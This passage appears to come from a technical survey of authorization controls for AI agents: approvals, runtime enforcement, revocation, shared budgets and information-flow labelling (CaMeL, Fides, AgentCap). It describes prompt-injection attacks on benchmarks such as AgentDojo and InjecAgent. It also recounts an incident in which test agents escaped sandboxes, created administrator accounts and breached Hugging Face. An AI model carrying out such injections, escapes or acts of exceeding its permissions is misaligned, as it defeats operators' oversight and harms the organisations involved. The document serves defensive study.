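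The system should then record exactly what the manager approved, so that later checks enforce the same limits. Approvals also need to expire. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue while the market changes. By the time it is due to go out, the trading agent's limits may have shrunk.

### Why an agent must not approve its own requests

If an agent could approve its own exceptions, an instruction that led it to attempt a forbidden action could also lead it to approve that action, so the approval step would add no check on the agent's decision. A company can also allow self-approval by accident. An agent that controls its user's browser may be able to accept a permission prompt, and a coding agent may be able to edit the file containing its own rules. The company therefore has to prevent the agent from answering the prompt or changing the rules.

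The data company Databricks says that agents under its system have no tool for removing or weakening a policy, and that adding a policy requires human approval. When several policies apply to an action, any one of them can block it. Databricks is describing its own product, but the design removes the most obvious way for an agent to approve its own exceptions.

People can also approve things they shouldn't. Shi and colleagues let an organisation set fixed rules that take priority over the policy for any task. If the finance manager's company forbids sending payroll records outside, an approved change to the report assistant's task policy can't override that rule. Shajari similarly sets a ceiling on an agent's authority. Changing conditions can reduce or restore that authority, but never raise it above the ceiling.

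### How often people get asked, and what they answer

Zhu and colleagues describe several ways existing systems ask users for permission. Claude asks before each call to a custom MCP server. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk operations automatically and asks about riskier ones, such as network access. Connectors for services like Gmail usually ask once, when the user sets them up. Asking every time gives the user the most control, but it interrupts their work and can tire them into agreeing without thinking. Asking once avoids these problems but leaves the user with little control afterwards.

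Anthropic has reported that users of its coding tool Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do may be harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve carelessly. Testing that would require measuring how often they approve requests they should have refused. But a person who nearly always has good reason to approve gets little practice at noticing a request they should refuse.

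Some designs reduce the number of approval prompts. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes added permissions and therefore needed approval. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of a person using an agent with Gmail for three months, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. These percentages aren't comparable, since the first is a share of policy changes and the second comes from simulated use of a single application. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related calls into one request. The manager could then approve "read these twelve records" once, and the assistant would ask again only if it needed a thirteenth.

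### What a reviewing model adds

A second model can review requests before a person sees them. It can read every action and consider context that is hard to put into a rule, such as whether deleting a database makes sense as part of a routine test. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, which applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The person then has fewer requests to read and may give each one more attention.

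The reviewer should be separate from the agent. AgentSpec has an option that makes the agent's own model reconsider an action, which may catch a careless mistake, but whatever misled the model may still be influencing it. A separate reviewer can also be misled if it reads the same text. Shi and colleagues tested three programs that use trained models to detect injected instructions, and found them ineffective on AgentDojo, with many missed attacks and false alarms. Those programs looked for suspicious text, so a reviewer that instead judges the proposed action against the user's task may do better.

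OpenAI preliminarily found that its auto-review, in which a model reviews an agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions tested. This is encouraging, but flagging an action in a test is different from stopping an agent that can try another way after a refusal. The result also depends on which dangerous actions OpenAI chose, and auto-review would still have missed some of them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 agents could share what worked, so a single missed action could have helped all of them. The share of dangerous actions flagged also means little without knowing the share of harmless actions flagged, since a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every dangerous action.

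These uncertainties matter less if the reviewing model can refuse an action or refer it to a person but can't add to the agent's permissions. A mistaken refusal would then take some of the manager's time, and an attack the model missed would still have to get past the written policy.

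## Checking every action while the agent runs, and withdrawing permission

The report assistant's written policy protects the company only if a component outside the model checks each attempted action against the policy and can block it. Where that component sits matters because much of what an agent does never appears as a tool call. The company also needs a way to change permissions during a task, for example if the manager withdraws her approval at 14:20.

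### Five places to check an action

Suppose the assistant is adding a chart to the report. It writes a short script and calls a tool that runs scripts. The call passes through a tool gateway, a component between the assistant and its tools. The gateway receives the tool name and arguments for each call, so it can block an e-mail to the wrong recipient. For the script, it receives only something like "run chart.py". If the policy lets the assistant run scripts in its work folder, the gateway allows the call.

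The running script can open files and connect to other machines with whatever permissions the operating system gives it. It makes no further tool calls, so none of this passes through the gateway. Reading the script beforehand helps only partly, because what it opens may depend on data it loads later. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports this gap in three coding agents. Each boundary covered individual tools, so an agent could use a shell command to do what another tool had blocked.

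A company can check actions at other points too, each with different information.

| Enforcement point | Information available | Example of what it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Tool name and arguments | A message to the wrong recipient | What a script does once it runs |
| Application, such as the document store | The record, the operation and the token | Reading a thirteenth record | What the agent later does with the record elsewhere |
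| Browser | Web requests that result from clicks | An order above a spending limit | Harmful text in a permitted comment |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | A script opening a file of keys | The purpose of a permitted connection |
| Network exit | Destination and volume of traffic | A connection to an unapproved address | Misuse of an approved address |

The document store can identify its own records more reliably than a gateway can. If a file name is a shortcut, someone might point it at a different file after the gateway has approved it. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that works out which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that same object. But checks inside an application protect only that application, and a company usually can't add them to a vendor's service.

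A check at the network exit covers every program behind it, including scripts, but only if there is no other way out. At OpenAI in July, there was also a way out through the package service.

### Confining programs and browsers

A program must make a system call, a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to another machine. Scripts make these calls too, so checking them covers most of what the gateway misses. *ClawLess* (2026) uses such checks to limit the scripts an agent runs to a subset of the agent's own permissions.

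*ActPlane* (2026) also checks actions in the operating system. Across 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It handles rules about single events and sequences of events, which made up 45% of its dataset, and leaves rules about the content of files to other software.

System calls, however, show little about the purpose of an action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) explains that a check at this level can detect that a program opened a connection but not that it is sending an e-mail. The specification therefore recommends checking actions at a gateway that has more context, with the operating system as a backstop. For the report assistant, the gateway would check the recipient of an e-mail, and the operating system would stop the chart script from accessing the payroll key.

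*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines MCP servers, many of which run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. Each server comes with a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular folders or web addresses, and the server runs in a container that gives it access to nothing else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

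Bühler and colleagues tested this with a hostile server that tried to steal a login key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. When AgentBound blocked only network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key at all.

AgentBound also stopped nine attacks from two public collections. It did not stop two attacks that stayed within granted permissions. One ran a harmful query on a database the server needed for its work. In the other, a server's description of its tool led the model to redirect a payment made through another server. AgentBound relies on the container software, so a flaw there could let a server escape its container.

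Browser agents need a different check because their tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule that allows a click at one point on the screen becomes meaningless when the page layout changes. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred an agent from navigating directly to a website, but it reached the site through a search engine. Their system instead checks the web requests that the browser sends. A site's developers publish a list that matches each request to an action such as "place order", and the policy sets rules for those actions.

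Meng and colleagues tested this on the software-development site GitLab. They simulated an attacker with complete control of the agent by replacing it with 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's actions directly. The policy allowed the agent to read and write issues, and the browser blocked all 12 attacks. Every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the result is good evidence that the browser enforces the policy, but little evidence about whether the policy would suit other tasks.

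ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It also depends on complete lists from developers. Where a list has gaps, the user has only the protection that existed before.

### AgentCap: permission for one call at a time

The report assistant's token for the document store lasts ten minutes and covers twelve records. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, go further and require a new permission for every call. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill:

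1. The agent proposes a call to the payment tool, with a recipient and an amount. It also declares an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay bill".
2. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions. The agent must not be suspended, and the tool must be in the catalogue. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, must have an acceptable source. The policy must permit the declared intent, and the agent's trust score must be high enough. The agent must have permission for any required earlier step, such as looking up the balance. Finally, the new permission must not create a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.
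3. If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token for this action, resource, agent and session. In the example policy, the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Otherwise the engine refuses and records the reason.
4. The agent presents the token with its call. A separate gateway checks the signature, expiry, revocation, remaining number of calls and identity of the agent. It also checks that the token matches the requested action and resource, then forwards the call to the tool.

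The recipient check addresses a problem that narrow tokens don't solve. If an injected line in a transaction record leads the agent to pay a stranger, the agent can still truthfully declare "pay bill". But the engine refuses the payment because the stranger's name appears only in untrusted text. It would accept a name the user had given.

The trust score changes with the agent's behaviour. After a normal action, a score t becomes t + 0.01(1 − t). After an anomaly, it becomes 0.7t. With the default starting score of 0.8, three anomalies in a row produce

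0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and is suspended after the third. Refused requests count as anomalies, so an agent that keeps probing for a gap soon loses its permissions.

An agent that makes an honest mistake receives the same penalty. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and by these formulas an agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal actions to return to that level. An outsider who can get the agent to attempt three forbidden actions can also shut it down. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and the number of anomalies before suspension ranged from one to ten. A legitimate request in each trial still went through, but this is a weak test of false alarms.

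They tested the whole system against 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another collection of hidden instructions. The last column compares completion of ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
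| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

Attacks fall sharply in every row. The losses in the last column are less certain, because each comes from a single run and amounts to between three and seven tasks. AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, and the InjecAgent test had 51.

Some of the attacks that got through with GPT-4o only tried to make the model write a particular answer, which involves no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect, and the rest used text from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore don't mean that the policies had no gaps. The attacks were also the same ones used without AgentCap, so nobody had adapted them to defeat it.

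Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand, with access to the user task descriptions, and finalized them before the tests. A company should expect more refusals, because its employees would ask for things that nobody had listed.

In the comparison with Progent, agents using GPT-4o completed 78.4% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, although Progent's developers had reported that it left task completion roughly unchanged. Part of the difference may come from who wrote the policies, since a model generated Progent's during the test.

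### Deciding again when conditions change

In continuous authorization, a system reconsiders an agent's permission whenever something relevant changes, even if the agent's token hasn't expired. For example, the task may change, the evidence that the agent is reliable may no longer apply, or the risk may rise.

Older research on usage control already allowed a system to reconsider access while somebody was using it. Shajari builds on that research in Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), which ties an agent's authority to evidence such as test results. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

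Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets and prices then start to swing wildly. The test report is still genuine, so it remains valid, but it doesn't apply to these conditions. ACCA identifies which claims about the agent relied on the report, then applies the company's policy to the evidence that remains. The agent might get a lower trading limit, need a person's approval for each order, or be restricted to making recommendations. Its authority can shrink although nobody has changed the agent, its credentials or the policy.

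Switching the report assistant to a newer model could have the same effect, since tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

Each version of an agent's authority has a number, which Shajari calls an epoch. The trading order waiting in the queue was approved in epoch 41, and reducing the agent's limit starts epoch 42. The component that submits orders to the broker compares the two numbers and rejects the order, which then needs a complete new decision. A second version number can track the conditions for a single action. Withdrawing the manager's approval would change that number without affecting the assistant's general authority.

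The system has to make the comparison at the last step before the order takes effect, but the epoch might still change after the comparison and before the broker accepts the order. To close this gap, the system must make the comparison and the trade a single step, which Shajari's tests did not cover. His prototype rejected outdated orders at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker, and kept the agent's authority in place after changes that shouldn't have affected it. The tests used scripted scenarios in one field. In practice, someone or something also has to detect the change, and if the market monitor broke, the old limit would stay in force.

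Companies often use services run by others, and those services need to be notified when access has ended. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one service to send signed messages about security events to others that have agreed to receive them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for this framework, such as notices that a login session has ended or a credential has changed. Shajari notes that cooperating services can use these signals to reduce access.

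The receiving service still decides what to do with a message, and if a message is late or lost, the agent keeps its access until the token expires. The company and the service would also need a shared way to identify a single agent's task. Otherwise, stopping the report assistant could end the manager's own session too.

### How many calls get through after withdrawal

Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date. This is fast and doesn't require contact with the authorization server, but it means the service doesn't know that somebody has withdrawn the token. If an agent makes r calls a second and the service takes at most T seconds to stop accepting the token, the number of calls after withdrawal is at most

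N = r × T

At five calls a second:

| How the service checks the token | Longest delay | Most calls after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only, one-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| Signature and expiry only, five-minute token | 300 seconds | 1,500 |
| Status check every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 150 |

If permission is withdrawn at a random moment, the average is about half of each maximum. With a status check on every call, only calls already under way would still go through, but each call would first require a request to the authorization server. A company might check every call for payments and deletions, and accept a delay of up to 30 seconds for reading ordinary files.

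Limiting how many calls a token allows can work better than shortening its lifetime. AgentCap's example payment token lasts 30 seconds but allows only one call, so the gateway would accept one payment in that time rather than 150. The authorization server also has to stop issuing new tokens, or the agent can get another.

The formula counts only the calls made after someone withdraws the permission. If responders take D seconds to notice a problem and decide to act, the total number of calls is r × (D + T). At OpenAI on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test runs. At five calls a second, that delay alone would allow about 100,000 calls, so a faster token check would have made little difference.

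### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking the assistant's access to the document store stops it from reading more records, but the assistant keeps whatever it has already read. If it has submitted a message to the mail service, revoking its credential doesn't cancel the message. Only the mail service can do that, and only while the message is still waiting to be sent. Revocation also can't take back a report that Alice has already received.

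An agent may also have created other access in the meantime, such as the administrator accounts on OpenAI's package service. Responders have to find and remove this access separately.

The hardest case is an action with an unknown outcome. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a purchase request that times out just before the user withdraws permission. Withdrawing permission blocks a second attempt, but the first may already have gone through. The system needs to keep a record of the request and the permission that allowed it, then check with the seller whether the purchase went through.

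### Two agents and one purchase

Suppose the finance manager lets an agent buy one laptop, and the agent gives the job to two sub-agents to try different shops. Each sub-agent has permission to buy one laptop and does so, so the company gets two laptops even though both sub-agents stayed within their limits.

Even if each sub-agent's limit is no larger than the original, sub-agents can exceed that limit together. AgentCap, for example, requires a child's budget to be no larger than its parent's. By itself, that rule would let a parent with a budget of one purchase give each of two children the same budget, so the gateway would have to count both children's purchases toward one total.

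A shared counter can also fail. If both sub-agents read "one purchase left" before either records a purchase, both go ahead. The system therefore has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step:

1. A sub-agent asks to reserve one purchase and gives the operation an identifier.
2. The system checks that one remains and immediately marks it as reserved. No other request can come between the check and the reservation.
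3. The sub-agent sends the order to the shop with the same identifier.
4. If the shop confirms the order, the system records the purchase as used. If the shop confirms that the order failed, the system releases the reservation. If nobody knows, the reservation stays.

The second sub-agent now gets a refusal at step 2. A limit on each order has a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two carts worth $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count matching requests and allow only one.

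Even a single agent can break the limit by retrying. If the shop's reply gets lost, the agent may assume that the order failed and place it again. Many services accept an identifier with each request and ignore repeats with the same identifier. This works for ordinary programs because they repeat exactly the same request. But an agent may react to a timeout by choosing a different shop or splitting the order, as Zhou and Zhang explain, and then the second request no longer looks like a repeat. The reservation therefore has to be tied to the manager's decision to buy one laptop, whichever shop the agent tries.

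While an order's outcome is unknown, the agent can't use the reserved purchase elsewhere, so a slow shop may hold up the whole task. Releasing the reservation after a few minutes would save time, but the company might get two laptops if the agent orders again and the first order also succeeds.

### Delay, failed tasks and outages

The systems measured delay in different ways, so these figures show the scale of the cost and don't rank the systems.

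| System | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| AgentCap | Less than 0.2 milliseconds for each step measured |
| AgentBound | About 150 to 400 milliseconds to start a server, then 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds per operation |
| ceLLMate | 7.25% to 15% longer page navigation |
| ActPlane | 1.9% to 8.4% longer overall |

ceLLMate's delay grew with the size of the site's list. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a list of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300. For most agents, the model's own response time would hide delays like these. AgentCap's figures are so small that a trip across a network to a separate gateway would probably take longer than the check itself.

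Refused work is likely to be a bigger problem than delay. Bühler and colleagues compared automatically written capability lists for 48 servers with lists that people wrote. In 23 of the 29 differences, the automatic list had left out a capability. These omissions are safe for the company's data, but they can stop a tool from working.

Rules can also conflict. In a customer-service policy, AgentCap's analysis software found that an agent could never get permission to delete a customer, because the steps required beforehand were incompatible with the deletion permission. Finding such a conflict before deployment causes much less trouble than leaving employees to discover it. AgentCap also gives the agent the reason for each refusal, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish.

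The checker may break down. A system fails closed if it refuses actions when it can't check them, and fails open if it lets them through. AgentCap fails closed, so if its policy engine stopped working, an agent could at most use up the tokens it already had. A browser extension can more easily fail open, because the browser usually keeps working if the extension stops.

Failing closed is safer for payments, but in a hospital or a power company it could block an urgent action. One compromise is to let an agent keep reading files it already has permission for during a short outage, but refuse anything that sends, spends or deletes. The company could also run a second checker, or give staff an emergency procedure that doesn't depend on the agent. An agent must not be able to cause an outage that removes its own limits. The agents in ExploitGym overloaded OpenAI's package service, apparently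 without intending to disable it, which suggests that an agent could cause such an outage by accident.

### OpenAI's hardening plan

OpenAI described changes to its research systems in its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The plan assumes that agents may find new flaws and take over a machine or a shared service, so security should not depend on any single control.

Much of the plan concerns outbound network connections. OpenAI is narrowing these to a small set of approved destinations, and high-risk workloads may have no route to the internet, either directly or through another service. If they need web material for a task, they have to get it from a controlled service that supplies stored copies. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, which neither an agent nor a compromised service should be able to change.

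High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from its host more strongly than an ordinary container. Two independent layers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, restrict the code's connections. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that the code can still reach. This is the change that most directly addresses how the agents got out in July.

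OpenAI is adding monitoring of machines, networks and the models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test when nobody answers the page, and on a way to halt every run of a particular type at once.

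The new rule on pausing may be the most important change. Under it, staff could have let the June run continue only with conclusive evidence that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

The two 30-minute targets add up to an hour. The agents took hours to spread from one Hugging Face worker to several clusters, so a pause within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. But some steps, such as creating the administrator accounts at OpenAI, took less than half an hour. People can't reliably respond that fast, so the limits on each action have to contain the agents until someone responds.

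## Controlling where data goes after it has been read

A check can limit an action only if it has enough information to determine what the action does. For an e-mail, that includes where the text came from as well as who receives it. Suppose the twelve records that the finance manager approved include R12, a list of individual salaries that nobody outside the company may see. The report assistant may read R12, and its policy lets it send the draft, D1, to Alice once the manager confirms. If the assistant copies the salaries into D1, the gateway still lets the message through, because the document and the recipient both match the policy. Only the manager could stop it, and she would have to reread the whole draft before confirming.

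Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy, combine and summarise it. A check on a message can then use the labels of all the data that went into it.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe rules for two labels. The secrecy label R(x) is the set of people who may read a value x. The trust label T(x) is 1 if x comes only from trusted sources and 0 if an outsider could have influenced it. When a program computes z from x and y,

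R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

T(z) = min(T(x), T(y))

For the report assistant, the labels might develop like this:

| What the draft contains | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures from R1 to R10 | Manager, Alice | Yes |
| The same, plus a supplier's invoice (R11) | Manager, Alice | No |
| The same, plus the salary list (R12) | Manager | No |

Before the assistant sends anything, the mail check requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must also come from trusted sources. The draft with the salaries can't go to Alice because she isn't one of its permitted readers. The draft without them can go because the manager chose the recipient, even though the invoice makes its text untrusted.

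In an ordinary agent, however, one model reads everything in a single conversation. Nobody can tell which sentences affected the model's next step, so everything it writes has to inherit the labels of the whole conversation. Once the model has read the invoice, its choice of Alice counts as untrusted, so the check also stops the harmless report.

### CaMeL: planning without seeing the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping the model that plans away from the data. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the report, the steps would be:

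1. A planner receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the records. It writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the records in a variable that the planner never sees.
3. When the task requires understanding text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model. This model can return a summary or an address, but it has no tools.
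4. The interpreter tracks the sources and permitted readers of each value. The summary inherits the restrictions on all twelve records.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
records = read(R1 to R12)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", records)
send(recipient = "Alice", content = summary)
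```

If the invoice contains a prompt injection with instructions to email the supplier, the quarantined model may follow them, but this can only change the summary. The program's only call to send mail goes to Alice, and in this example the policy function blocks that call because of the salaries.

The labels also matter when the recipient's address comes from the data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan has the quarantined model find Bob's address in a channel's messages and then sends a message to that address. Someone who can post in the channel could supply a different address without changing the plan. CaMeL can refuse the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

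The planner has to write the whole program before it sees any results. Developers therefore have to specify the format of each tool's output, and many tool descriptions omit it. The planner also can't handle a request like "do whatever Alice's e-mail asks" unless it lists the possible actions beforehand.

### How Fides differs

Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data more restricted than the conversation so far, Fides puts the restricted part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without opening it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels, which may rule out later calls.

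Suppose a user asks an agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a separate variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

This flexibility can greatly increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88× tokens over an undefended agent, and the Fides version added 29.6×, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. Neither design can guarantee that what appears on the screen is genuine. For example, if a plan includes closing a cookie notice, a web page can display a fake one.

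### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of hidden instructions that most of this research uses. Its 97 ordinary tasks are set in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The original paper had 629 attack cases, and recent tests use 949.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o. The percentages show tasks completed when there was no attack.

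| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks in all settings | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, but the average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for Fides. The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to choose its steps based on the content of the data. Fides did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 instead of 41%.

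A manual review removed cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly from the attack counts. It also removed attacks that only altered text, so the zeros don't mean that every summary was accurate. Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts would get past the checks.

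In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks off and on, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The last column excludes CaMeL runs under attack that did not finish.

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
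| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL keeps the planner away from the data even when its checks are off, and this separation alone defeated nearly every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the plan would not normally include. Attacks of this kind still succeeded in two runs, one with each model, on a task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner had written a loop that could carry out any tool call the file named.

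Turning the checks on stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Other systems have the same problem. Garby and colleagues report that the system in Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova's *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to test the newest models well. On a multi-agent version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences. Yet Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova note that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. CaMeL and Fides are useful because their checks work whether or not the model detects an attack, and a benchmark that a model can pass unaided doesn't measure that benefit.

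### When labels spread too far

Each new source can only shrink the set of permitted readers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the team that developed Fides, gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered e-mails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both e-mails has the readers

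{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send it to Marco by itself. This is the right outcome if the reply mentions the figures. But if the model had merely read Priya's e-mail earlier in the conversation, the same rule would stop it from telling Marco that Alex is free for lunch.

Keeping data in separate variables reduces the problem, because the conversation takes on a variable's labels only if the planner reads it. A planner can also avoid reading data it doesn't need. In one Slack task, Fides's planner made the conversation untrusted by listing all the channels, although the user had already named the right one. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova let a model keep its tools when it reads untrusted data, and they restrict only the calls it makes afterwards.

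According to the 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, tracking methods still add substantial delay, and the field needs principled rules for relaxing labels when it is safe.

### Releasing data on purpose

Alice may need the company's total salary cost, but the total inherits the restrictions on R12. Declassification means deliberately widening the set of people who may read a value. The company could write a rule that declassifies the total but not the individual salaries, and only if the list covers enough people that nobody could work out one person's pay.

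An injected instruction must not be able to trigger the release of restricted data. Microsoft's example policy for Teams, its chat service, lets an agent disclose such data if only trusted sources have influenced the agent's context. Otherwise, the policy allows the message if everyone in the channel may already read the data. If some of them may not, it asks a person whether to send the message and names those who would gain access. The policy wouldn't stop a model from disclosing something by mistake in a trusted context, because a trusted context shows only that no outsider prompted the disclosure.

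Endorsement does the same for trust, by allowing an untrusted value to influence a protected action. Randori's planner can write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, Randori completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31.

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail. Labels can't resolve this case because the user told the agent to rely on the file. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats the system is meant to stop. Asking the user to confirm the payee and amount could help if the user knows what they should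 be.

### When one word decides

An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. Fides can include an answer's type in the answer's label. A policy could then let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while preventing untrusted free text from doing so, because free text can contain an injected instruction.

One bit is still enough to answer Zhou and Zhang's question of whether a draft is approved for release. If the quarantined model looks for the answer in the draft itself, anyone who can edit the draft can make the answer yes. A policy could instead accept a yes only if it comes from the manager's approval record.

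An agent that may release one bit of a secret at a time also needs a limit on the total it releases, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so those tests don't show how well Fides handles them.

### Where labels get lost

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public note to "profit" and changes it to "loss" only if a secret figure is negative. If the figure is positive, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the note's public label in place. Anyone who reads the note learns that the figure is positive. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside its interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

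Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Suppose the report assistant and the reviewing agent both use CaMeL, and the assistant puts its summary into the request "Check this draft". The reviewer's planner treats the entire request as coming from its user, including any line that came from the supplier's invoice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three CaMeL agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction in the database led the last agent to e-mail the data to an outsider as well.

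They also proved that securing each agent separately is not enough. If agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, that data can change the plan for at least one request.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction for the receiving planner and a set of variables that the planner doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels on the variables. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and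 0.85 points. These tests show that outsiders couldn't change the agents' plans, but they used no secrecy policies, so they don't show whether restricted data stayed with its permitted readers.

An ordinary service may also drop the labels. If the assistant saves its draft in a document store that doesn't keep them, an agent that opens the draft the next day has no record that it contains salaries. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

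### What has been proved

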